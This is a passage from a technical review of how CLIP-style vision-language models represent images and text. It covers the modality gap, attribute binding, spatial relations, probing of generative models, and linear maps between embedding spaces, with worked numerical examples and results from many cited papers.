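For example, let *g* point from the average caption to the average image and have length 0.82. An image has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog", 0.28 with "cat" and a dot product of 0.30 with *g*. The dot product of *g* with "dog" is −0.30, and with "cat" it is −0.35:

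| Operation | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Add *g* to the captions | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Add *g* to the captions and rescale them to length 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Subtract *g* from the images | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Rescaling changes which caption ranks first because the shifted captions have different lengths. Neither change in ranking would occur if "dog" and "cat" had the same dot product with *g*. Chowers and colleagues use this fact to close the gap without changing how the captions rank. Before shifting the captions, they remove from *g* every direction in which the captions vary, so all captions have the same dot product with what is left.

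In real models, captions differ enough along the gap direction to affect classification. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the images' average position along this direction from every image vector, which changed 27% of CLIP's and SigLIP's classifications. Average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% went from wrong to right.

### Using a text probe on images

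A probe trained on captions may fail on images even if both encode the property in the same way. Suppose a probe for outdoor scenes, with weight vector *w* and a threshold of 0, gives outdoor captions a score of 1 and indoor captions −1. If every image vector equals its caption vector plus *g*, and *w*·*g* is 3, outdoor images score 4 and indoor images score 2, so the probe labels them all as outdoor. It still scores every outdoor image above every indoor one, so a new threshold would fix it, as would subtracting the average caption vector from the captions and the average image vector from the images.

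The vectors for real images and captions differ by more than a constant offset. Schrodi and colleagues found that the coordinates whose averages differed most between images and captions varied a great deal in one kind of vector and hardly at all in the other. If a coordinate barely varies among captions, a probe trained on captions has little evidence for choosing that coordinate's weight, but the weight can strongly affect the probe's predictions for images.

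CLIP's image and text vectors may also arrange concepts differently. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the vectors for each class and ranked its nearest classes, once using images and once using text. They compared the rankings with a measure that is 0 for identical orders, 1 for reversed orders and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. CLIP scored 0.34 for ten classes and about 0.50 for 100 classes. The rankings could still agree on the closest classes, because the measure gives equal weight to the order of distant ones. But the scores suggest that a constant shift would not make a text probe fully reliable on images.

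A probe trained on images avoids these problems, so it can stay accurate while CLIP's comparison of images and text gets worse. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found this pattern in a grid of 30 CLIP architectures. With an image encoder of 86 million parameters, enlarging the text encoder from 37 million to 145 million lowered the average score on tasks that compare images with text from 38.2% to about 37.0%. The distance between matching images and captions grew, but linear probes on the image vectors did not get worse and often improved. Stronger regularisation of the text encoder alone raised the comparison score to 39.3%, so at least part of the problem was overfitting.

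### What closing the gap changes

Early attempts to close the gap had small and inconsistent effects. Liang and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 and other tasks' CLIP vectors by various amounts and reported the best result for each task. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects, rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger gap, while accuracy on satellite images rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller one. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better. However, model size was more strongly associated with performance, and after they controlled for factors like this, smaller gaps were associated with better performance.

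Part of the inconsistency comes from using "closing the gap" for different operations. Sharma and Saxena compared four of them on three tasks: classifying images, finding the right caption for an image or the reverse, and searching a collection that mixes images and captions:

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Recall in ordinary retrieval | Ranking score in mixed search (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
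| Subtract the average position along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.13 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.14 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.12 |
| Subtract each kind's full average and rescale | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.17 |

Every operation improves mixed search because the gap between image and text vectors otherwise dominates the ranking. When the query is a caption, the gap places all the other captions above the image it describes. The score counts only the matching item of the other type as correct, so it was close to zero before any operation.

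Rescaling the vectors after deleting the gap direction does extra damage because it lengthens some more than others. In ordinary retrieval, Sharma and Saxena found that deleting and rescaling reduced recall from 85.1% to 70.7%, and that correcting for the vectors' different lengths brought it back to 84.4%.

#### Concentrated predictions

In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted image and caption vectors towards each other by equal amounts. Small shifts often improved classification, but larger ones reduced accuracy even as the gap continued to shrink. At the least accurate setting for each of ten datasets, the shift turned a total of 33,804 correct answers into wrong ones. On average, 67.2% of these errors in a dataset were assigned to five classes.

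The term −*g*·*t* from the derivation largely predicts which classes images are wrongly assigned to. When the shift was large enough to bring the two averages together, its average rank correlation with the number of images assigned to each class was 0.74. Subtracting this bias from the scores made the predictions less concentrated in every dataset and recovered some of the lost accuracy in most. This is good evidence that the shift itself causes the problem, but only for this simple method. A method that retrains the encoders reduced the gap without a similar loss.

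#### Grouping by meaning

Closing the gap should help more in tasks where images and captions about the same subject must form one group than in retrieval. If the images lie a distance δ on one side of the group's centre and the captions lie δ on the other, the gap adds δ² to the average squared distance from the centre. Retrieval is less sensitive to the gap because the right caption only has to score higher than the others.

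Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, tested this by adding two terms to CLIP's loss. One pulls matching images and captions together, and the other spreads the pairs across the space. They compared the result on COCO with ordinary training and with a fixed temperature, a remedy associated with *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024):

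| Training | Gap | Clustering score (0–100) | Right match ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 12.98 | 74.6% |
| Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 12.99 | 73.2% |
| Two added terms | 0.03 | 23.63 | 70.3% |

On COCO, the added terms nearly doubled the clustering score but lowered retrieval by 4.3 points. The fixed temperature removed about three-quarters of the gap without improving the clustering score. The clustering gain may therefore come from matching pairs being closer together or vectors being more evenly spread as much as from the smaller gap. On a video dataset, though, the fixed temperature raised the clustering score from 23.3 to 31.3.

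Retraining can narrow the gap without harming retrieval. Mager and colleagues changed the loss so that it also compares images with images and captions with captions. After fine-tuning on COCO, their model had a smaller gap and better classification than one fine-tuned with CLIP's usual loss, and its retrieval scores were similar.

#### Robustness

Closing the gap can also make CLIP's answers more stable. Suppose small random errors ε affect a caption vector. The squared distance between the image and the caption becomes

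$$\lVert x-t-\varepsilon\rVert^2=\lVert x-t\rVert^2-2\,\varepsilon\cdot(x-t)+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The middle term grows with the distance between image and caption, so a gap amplifies the errors. If an image and a caption are 1.2 apart, with a component of 0.8 along a perpendicular gap, closing the gap reduces their distance to 0.89 and the middle term by about a quarter. The differences between captions that determine the answer stay the same.

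Chowers and colleagues found this effect in several models. With their safe shift, accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same, but the models changed their answers less often when random noise or rounding altered the vectors. Accuracy on reworded answers also improved, although rewording does not produce the kind of random error that the proof assumes.

### Are similarities between images reliable?

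Because CLIP's loss never compares two images directly, several researchers have concluded that similarities between its image vectors are poorly calibrated. This is called the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis. In the usual example, the vectors of two cat photos are less similar to each other than one of them is to the vector of a dog photo. The hypothesis also seemed to explain why converting an image into an artificial caption before comparing it with other images improved retrieval.

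The theoretical argument is that a caption leaves an image vector some freedom. In two dimensions, the images (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have a similarity of 0.6 with the caption (1, 0), but their similarity with each other is −0.28. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that training uses many captions. A second caption at (0, 1) has similarities of 0.8 and −0.8 with the two images and tells them apart. In general, if the rows of *T* are *d* linearly independent caption vectors in *d* dimensions, and *S* contains their similarities with all the images, then

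$$X^\top=T^{-1}S$$

gives every image vector in *X*. The similarities between images, $XX^\top$, follow from these vectors. Image–text similarities therefore determine image–image similarities completely.

That conclusion requires exact image–text similarities, but training only approximates them. If all the captions have second coordinates between −0.01 and 0.01, the two images above differ by at most 0.016 in their similarity with any caption. A small error in the image–text similarities could then hide a large difference between the images. By this argument, image–image similarities are not arbitrary, but they may still be inaccurate when the images differ in directions where captions hardly vary.

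Herzog and Wang's comparisons with other models are more persuasive. On a simple dataset of cats and dogs, CLIP's retrieval score was 87.1 with image queries and 99.3 with text queries. But DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored only 81.8 and 84.3 with image queries. A lack of image–image training therefore cannot explain CLIP's lower score. A single photo of a cat also shows a pose, a background and a style, and the query does not specify which of these the user wants to match.

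If this explanation is right, comparing images only along relevant directions should improve retrieval. Herzog and Wang projected image vectors onto the main directions in which captions of the form "a photo of a ..." vary between ImageNet classes. This raised a small CLIP model's average retrieval score over 13 datasets from 41.6 to 49.0, while converting images into artificial captions raised it only to 42.9. Because the projection removes information about the background, it lowered scores for matching driving scenes by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 point for time of day.

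SigLIP2, which adds an image-only training objective, scored only slightly higher than SigLIP on the same datasets, averaging 58.6 compared with 57.2, and the projection improved both by about the same amount. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. Herzog and Wang say that their experiments do not strictly disprove misalignment, but the experiments do show that a low image–image score is weak evidence for it, because plain cosine similarity reflects pose and background as well as the property being tested.

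## Object attributes and spatial relations in vision-language models

CLIP must represent which colour belongs to which object to tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". This ability is called binding. It is the clearest test of whether information is missing from CLIP's vectors or present but unused, because an experimenter can swap the two colours without changing anything else.

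### The swapped-caption test

The test gives CLIP an image and two captions, one correct and one with two attributes swapped. CLIP passes if the correct caption has the higher cosine similarity to the image, so guessing would be right half the time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They concluded that CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection in which nothing connects "red" to "cube". They argued that a model can do well at CLIP's training task without using word order, and that training therefore does little to reward binding attributes to objects.

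In tests that use real photographs, a swapped caption such as "a table on a cup" is implausible even without the picture, so a high score does not prove that a model has compared the caption with the image. Scenes of simple shapes avoid this problem, since a blue cube is as plausible as a red one. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP picked the correct caption 56% of the time. On two sets of rendered animals, it scored 51% and 50%.

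### Probes for the colour of each object

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object to test whether the vectors contain the pairings at all. The probe for cubes, for example, received the vector of an image with a red cube and a blue cylinder and had to predict "red" from eight possible colours. Other probes did the same with caption vectors. The test scenes used pairings absent from the training set.

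| Vectors | Probes on images | Probes on captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CLIP fine-tuned to name the colours | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Encoders trained to ignore binding | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Guessing among eight colours | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The third row is a better baseline than guessing, because a vector that only lists the two colours in a scene lets a probe choose between two answers instead of eight and be right about half the time. For this row, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to report which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders were right more than half the time, probably because nothing in the training removed traces of the pairings. Probes on CLIP's image vectors were still far more accurate. The margin for captions was smaller, but the probes made almost no mistakes there.

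Crowded scenes make the pairings harder to read, especially from images. Accuracy for captions stayed above 0.8 however many objects they mentioned, while accuracy for images fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many.

A search task gives further evidence that the image vectors contain more than a list of concepts. The task was to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where it adds no new colour or shape. Linear probes detected it with more than 80% accuracy among up to 35 objects. Accuracy was at chance for probes on an untrained CLIP and for the trained CLIP's own comparison of images with captions.

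### A linear map that restores the match

Two encoders can both represent binding while their dot product ignores it. Suppose the first coordinate stands for everything that two scenes share, and the image encoder stores the pairing in the second coordinate but the text encoder stores it in the third:

| Scene | Image vector | Caption vector |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 0.3, 0) | (1, 0, 0.3) |
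| Blue cube, red sphere | (1, −0.3, 0) | (1, 0, −0.3) |

Each image has a dot product of 1 with both captions, so choosing between them by dot product is no better than chance. A matrix that moves the captions' third coordinate into second place changes the dot product to 1.09 for the correct caption and 0.91 for the wrong one.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix *A* of this kind and replaced CLIP's comparison with

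$$f(x)\cdot A\,g(y)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the image vector and *g*(*y*) the caption vector. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves CLIP unchanged, and the encoders stay frozen throughout. Each training batch contains a scrambled copy of every caption, and the loss lowers the image's similarity to these copies.

| Test | CLIP | With the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: correct or swapped caption | 0.58 | 0.95 |
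| CLEVR: correct caption among all captions | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Photographs: attributes (ARO) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Photographs: relations (ARO) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Photographs: swapped words (SugarCrepe) | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues created the ARO benchmark. SugarCrepe is a later benchmark whose incorrect captions sound natural. The matrix for the photographs was learned from COCO captions.

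The CLEVR result is strong evidence that binding was present but unused, because a matrix applied to a finished caption vector cannot add information about the scene. The matrix also raised the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and the text probes from 0.20 to 0.75.

The gains on photographs need more caution. Some of the improvement on ARO may come from a shortcut. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives of a real caption often produces an odd sentence, and because CLIP's image vectors all share a common component, the matrix can learn to give odd captions a low score whatever the image shows. SugarCrepe is less vulnerable to this shortcut, but the gain there fell from 0.12 to 0.06 when the matrix was trained on general web captions instead of COCO. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects.

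### Scene vectors as sums of object vectors

Linear probes find the pairings easily because CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of the vectors for its objects, according to Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it. The sum of two object vectors predicted the vector of the combined scene with an R² of 0.90 for captions and 0.78 for CLEVR images.

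The object vectors can also be used to edit a scene's vector. Subtracting the vector for "red cube" and adding the one for "blue cube" gives a vector that closely resembles that of the same scene with a blue cube instead. On CLEVR, probes identified the intended objects in 98% of such edited vectors. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted both object vectors from an image's vector, the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell from 0.96 to 0.01.

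A sum of object vectors preserves binding only if the object vectors are more than sums of their attributes. The vector for a red cube can be split into a part for its colour, a part for its shape and a remainder that belongs to the combination:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+e_{\text{red cube}}$$

If all the remainders were zero, the red cube with the blue sphere would have the same vector as the blue cube with the red sphere, because both would be the sum of the same four parts. The difference between the two scenes is therefore

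$$\big(e_{\text{red cube}}+e_{\text{blue sphere}}\big)-\big(e_{\text{blue cube}}+e_{\text{red sphere}}\big)$$

Here, all the information about binding is in this interaction, which is the same kind that would spoil the analogy between "king" and "queen" in a word embedding.

The remainders are a small part of the vectors. When each object's position is taken into account, single concepts explain 84% of the variance in captions and 71% in images of rendered animals, and whole objects raise these figures to 92% and 84%. Unlike a probe, CLIP's comparison cannot amplify the remainders, and it gets the pairing right only if the image encoder's remainders point in the same direction as the text encoder's.

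### Rules that extend to new objects

Uselis and colleagues suggest that the remainders do not align because CLIP has no simple rule for producing them. To test this, they trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' attributes, then tested the networks on scenes containing only objects absent from training.

The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts but rarely the right objects. Accuracy on concepts exceeded 80% once training covered more than 30% of the objects. For CLIP's image vectors, accuracy on objects never exceeded 20%, even with wider networks or methods based on decision trees. CLIP seems to have a separate remainder for each combination, as if it had memorised them one by one. Two encoders that memorise combinations separately won't necessarily agree on those that were rare or absent in their training data.

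This may not conflict with the linear map's success on CLEVR, where one matrix aligned the remainders across the whole test set. Koishigarina and colleagues say their matching test measures only binding, not generalisation to new combinations, whereas Uselis and colleagues held out entire objects. Fitting the matrix with some objects left out would show whether the alignment extends to them.

Other models can learn a rule that extends to objects not seen in training. Uselis and colleagues used a CLIP-style loss to train pairs of small transformers from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes with up to two objects. One encoder read the scene, and the other read a query naming an object or a single concept. In the test, the models had to rank the objects in a scene above objects made by swapping their attributes, and no test object had appeared in training.

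With 400 possible objects, the models succeeded only after training covered about half of them. With 2,500 or more objects, about 30% coverage was enough. With 125,000, increasing coverage from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

The successful models combined concepts by something close to multiplication. Let red be 1 and blue −1, and let cube be 1 and sphere −1. Multiplying colour by shape gives 1 for a red cube and 1 for a blue sphere, so a scene containing both has a total of 2. A blue cube and a red sphere give −1 each, for a total of −2. The rule needs only one number for each concept, so it also works for combinations that the model has never seen.

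Uselis and colleagues compared several formulas of this kind on the trained models' vectors. A purely additive formula recovered the concepts but not the objects. The best formula also included an entry-by-entry product of vectors, with one vector for each concept in the scene and different vectors for the first and second object. Among about 500 models, those that followed this formula more closely were better at recognising new objects. When applied to CLIP, the formula recovered concepts but almost no objects.

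These experiments show that a model with two separate encoders and a dot product can bind attributes to objects, but not that more web data would teach CLIP to do so. The small models were trained on queries that named exact objects, whereas a web caption can usually match its picture without distinguishing a red cube from a blue one.

### The claim of a built-in trade-off

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that no space of CLIP's kind can represent the basic content of images correctly and also represent binding, spatial relations or negation.

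Their argument about binding has two steps. An image of two objects should be as similar as possible to the vectors of those objects and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best place for the image is the sum of its two object vectors, scaled to length 1. The second step describes how an attribute changes an object. The image vector of object *x* with attribute *a* is

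$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

where *t*(*a*) is the text vector of the attribute, δ is a small number, and *p* is the same for both objects. Adding up the vectors for a red cube and a blue sphere then gives the same total as for a blue cube and a red sphere, so the two images become indistinguishable.

The conclusion depends on the second step, which sets the remainders to zero. Kang and colleagues argue that the result still holds if the equation has a random error, but the remainders in a trained model need not be random. The first step is also stricter than their requirement for basic content, which is that correct descriptions score higher than wrong ones. A model can meet that requirement without placing each image at the best possible point.

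A small counterexample satisfies both requirements. It has one coordinate each for red, blue, cube and sphere, and a fifth for the pairing. The two scenes are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.5), and the query "red cube" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5). The query's dot product is 2.25 with the first scene, which contains a red cube, and 1.75 with the second. The query "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and scores 1 with both scenes, while a query for a colour absent from both would score 0. Scaling the scenes to length 1 does not affect these comparisons, because the scenes are equally long.

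CLIP is further evidence against the claim. Probes read the colour of each object from CLIP's image vectors with 96% accuracy, which would be impossible if swapped scenes had identical vectors. Uselis and colleagues also found that their small models recognised concepts and objects in the same space, and concluded that the two are compatible.

Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on their proof. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each patch of an image before it produces a single vector for the whole image. Kang and colleagues compared every patch with every word piece of the caption and trained a small network to score the resulting table of similarities. On What's Up, a test of spatial relations between objects, their best version scored 63.7%, compared with 30.5% for the CLIP model it was built on and 25% for guessing.

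### Spatial words in caption vectors

Spatial relations are a harder case than colours because some of the information fades before it reaches the final vector. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) tested whether CLIP's text encoder preserves information about a single changed word. They built captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human-labelled objects, attributes and relations. Each caption has up to five sentences, such as "A tree is behind a tan cow." An edit changes one colour or one spatial relation, for example "behind" to "in front of".

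A linear probe learns to name the colour or relation from the original captions. It then has to name the new one in edited captions about other images. The score, called EICS, is

$$\mathrm{EICS}=P(\text{probe names the new label})-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}$$

where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of possible labels, 12 for colours and 16 for relations. Chance is 0, and a perfect probe scores 0.917 for colours and 0.938 for relations.

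As a baseline, Garg and Shani trained the same kind of probe on word counts. The baseline is far from perfect because a five-sentence caption usually contains several relations, and the counts do not identify the one the experimenters edited. But the new word is in the caption, so a good text encoder should do at least as well as the baseline.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
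| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP, end of the caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| CLIP, average over the whole caption | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| CLIP, at the edited word | 0.917 | 0.930 |

The second row matters most because CLIP computes the caption's final vector from its internal state at the end of the caption. That state keeps 94% of the baseline score for colours but only 19% for relations. The last row shows that the text encoder represents the relation at the word's own position, but much of that information is lost when the encoder condenses the caption.

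Garg and Shani checked several other explanations. Wider text encoders did no better. On descriptions written by people, CLIP kept 97% of the baseline score for colours but 31% for relations, so the artificial sentences do not explain the gap.

Two checks make the loss look less severe. Treating near-synonyms such as "under" and "beneath" as one label raised CLIP's score for relations to 0.227, compared with 0.375 for word counts, so some of the errors were confusions between near-synonyms. Caption length also affected the results. When the caption contained only the edited sentence, CLIP scored 0.487 for relations, or 52% of the baseline, compared with 98% for colours.

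It is still partly unclear whether the rest of the relational information is lost or just hard to read. Changing a relation barely changes the caption's internal state. The average cosine similarity between the states before and after the edit is 0.992, compared with 0.943 for colour edits. The two states still differ, so the relation is not completely missing. A nonlinear probe scored only 0.086, which is evidence against a hidden nonlinear encoding. However, the relation probes were trained on only about 1,200 captions, which is few for detecting a weak signal. The evidence suggests that relational information is severely weakened in long captions and partly weakened in short ones.

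CLIP also keeps little information about which object is where. Garg and Shani trained a probe to tell captions such as "cat on mat" from reversed ones such as "mat on cat", and it was right 57.4% of the time. A method that used only word counts could not exceed 50%, because both captions contain the same words. Even the probe's small advantage may come from plausibility, because the original order usually describes the more likely scene.

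### Left and right in image vectors

Garg and Shani did not probe image vectors. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, did so for ten image encoders from CLIP and related models, using the What's Up photographs. In these, one object stays in place while another moves from its left to its right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolated the relevant part of each vector by subtracting the vector of the mirrored photograph:

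$$z^-(I)=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(\text{mirrored }I)\big)$$

Whatever a photograph and its mirror image have in common, such as which objects are present, cancels out. Linear probes on the remaining part told left from right with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the encoder. But when the models' own comparison of images with captions was used to choose between a photograph and its mirror image, the caption had almost no effect, and accuracy was 0.47 to 0.51.

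Better wording did not help much. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that would separate left from right. On new photographs, the best pairs stayed near chance for nine encoders and reached about 0.68 for the tenth. Combining caption vectors can give directions that work better, with the best reaching 0.69 to 0.97, but ordinary sentences do not produce these directions. For these photographs, as with the colours in CLEVR, the embeddings contain information about left and right that is not used when matching images to ordinary captions.

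Mostajabdaveh and Zhou got a different result with a second set of images, in which they pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped their places, so that the same two positions were always occupied. The final image vectors showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but did not reliably show which object was on which side. Linear probes reached at most 0.59 on the full set and nonlinear ones 0.61, although the nonlinear probes easily found a planted signal of the same strength.

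A simple calculation on the patch vectors still identified the correct one of four arrangements with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.99. Judging by these probes, the information is lost when the encoder pools its patches into one vector. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar case for colour and shape, using a probe that selects patches instead of averaging them.

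The photographs may have been easier because only one object moves, so a probe could detect which side of the picture is fuller without recognising either object. The pasted scenes remove this cue, which makes them a stricter test of whether the vector links an object to its position.

The calculation on patches needs no training. It multiplies each patch vector by the patch's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and averages the results. For the query "A left of B", it subtracts the text vector for A from the text vector for B and takes the dot product of the difference with this average. The dot product is high when patches that resemble B lie to the right of patches that resemble A. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested it on pairs of COCO photographs that showed the same two kinds of object in opposite arrangements. Average accuracy over the ten encoders rose from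 0.52 to 0.87.

Training on more spatial captions had no such effect. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch and varied how many captions stated a true spatial relation. Even when every caption did, the models performed at chance when choosing between left and right. The text vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. People use the two words in almost the same contexts, so the contrastive loss seldom has to separate them, much as word2vec gives similar vectors to words with the same neighbours.

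### Answers from generative models

In a generative vision-language model such as LLaVA, the language model usually receives many patch vectors instead of one vector for the whole image, so it can avoid the information loss that pooling causes in CLIP. Its answers can still be much less accurate than a probe's predictions from the same vectors.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including finding matching points in two images. The full models often performed near chance on tasks that could be solved from the encoders' vectors. Fu and colleagues also probed the visual information at every layer of the full model, and accuracy stayed close to that of the encoder alone. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual information. *Vision language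 models are blind* (2024) had found the same pattern on two simpler tasks, where probes on the encoder scored at least 99.47%.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three vision-language models built on CLIP and found that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in the visual vectors.

A vision-language model can encode the correct spatial relation internally and still answer with a wrong one. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) studied cases in which seven models chose a wrong relation after the researchers added another spatial option to the question. A linear probe on the internal vector at the last token, from which the model begins its answer, identified the true relation in 99.8% of these cases. The probe was trained only on scenes that the models answered correctly. With a blank image,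 its accuracy fell to 13.7%, below chance, so its success did not come from the wording of the question.

The largest gap is in colours and counting. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes and asked them to count the cubes of each colour. An answer was marked correct only if every count was right. People scored 93.3%, and the best of 16 models scored 7.2%. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%, but a probe on the visual vectors entering its language model recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects.

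Part of this gap comes from the probe's training on labelled examples. Fine-tuning Qwen's language model on 800 such objects, with the vision encoder frozen, raised its score to 68.6%. The encoder's vectors therefore already contained enough information for this higher score, and the language model could learn to use it.

But learning to report the counts did not make the model use them to answer other questions. When asked which colours were most common, the fine-tuned model was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. Even for objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it answered only 40.8% of these questions correctly from the images.

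## Whether images and text share one geometry

A generative vision-language model has to convert image vectors into vectors that its language model can use. If the image encoder and language model arrange concepts the same way, one simple conversion should work for every concept, even those missing from the model's captioned training images. Otherwise the model has to learn the conversion piece by piece. Researchers first studied this kind of conversion between languages.

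### Linear maps between languages

Word vectors for the English numbers "one" to "five" and for their Spanish translations form similar shapes, although the two sets come from separate training runs. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, therefore looked for a single matrix *W* that turns each English vector into the vector of its translation. They chose *W* to minimise

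$$\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-z_i\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of an English word and $z_i$ that of its Spanish translation. They fitted *W* to the 5,000 most frequent English words and tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors trained on billions of words of news, the right translation came first for 53% of the test words and was among the first five for 75%.

None of the test words were used to fit *W*, so the matrix could not have simply stored their translations. Similar spelling does not explain the result either. With vectors trained on smaller corpora, the correct Czech word was among the matrix's top five candidates 47% of the time, compared with 9% for matching words by spelling.

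The match between languages is approximate, though an inexact map can evidently still be useful. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of the vocabulary and found that these maps differed, so no single linear map fits the whole vocabulary exactly.

### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same reality. One of the paper's arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that solve many tasks should become more alike.

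"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured agreement between image models and language models using pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, it found the ten images nearest to the image in the image model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that belong to the same pairs, so three matches out of ten give 0.3. The average score was higher for language models that predicted text better. CLIP's image encoders, which learn from captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did.

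Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses capture different information, which limits how far their representations can converge. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The hypothesis also depends on what counts as the same representation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", and researchers can define that transform in various ways. Requiring the two sets of vectors to match after a rotation is much stricter than allowing any linear map.

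*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the measured agreement but regards the idea of an underlying reality more fundamental than the data as unmotivated. Huh and colleagues themselves suggested, less philosophically, that the models' Gram matrices may converge to the same PMI matrix (recounted in Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026). That would extend the theory of word embeddings to models of other kinds of data.

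### When an exact linear map exists

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that vision and language representations will not fully converge, however large the models become. Their argument starts from a condition for an exact linear map. Let $v_i$ be the vector of concept *i* in one space and $w_i$ its vector in the other. A linear map *T* with $T(v_i)=w_i$ for every concept exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

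$$\sum_i a_iv_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_iw_i=0$$

Every linear relation in the first space must therefore also hold in the second. If the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the word vector for "zebra" must also be the sum of the other two. This condition is necessary because a linear map sends sums to sums and zero to zero. It is also sufficient, because a linear map that sends a maximal independent set of the first space's concept vectors to their counterparts will then send the remaining ones to theirs.

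Sharing some analogies is not enough, as a small example from Gideoni and colleagues shows:

| Concept | First space | Second space |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

In both spaces, B − A equals D − C, so the analogy holds. In the first space, D is also four times A. In the second, D is (4, 2), but four times A is (4, 4). No linear map can take the first space to the second, because the second coordinate contains information that the first space lacks.

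A map in the opposite direction is easy because it only has to drop the second coordinate. In the difficult direction, the best straight line through the four points is still a fairly good approximation. It predicts second coordinates of 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1 instead of 1, 1, 2 and 2, with an R² of 0.8.

The direction of the map matters for images and text too. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the caption "green" does not specify the exact shade, and that no adapter, however complex, can restore it. That prevents an exact map from captions to images. A captioning model maps images to text, so it can discard the shade. It has a problem only where the text contains information the image does not show.

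### Similarities between images and between captions

An exact match under rotation requires more than an exact linear map, because all dot products between concepts must be the same in both spaces. The two sets of vectors must therefore have the same Gram matrix. If the vectors have length 1, any two images must be exactly as similar to each other as their captions are.

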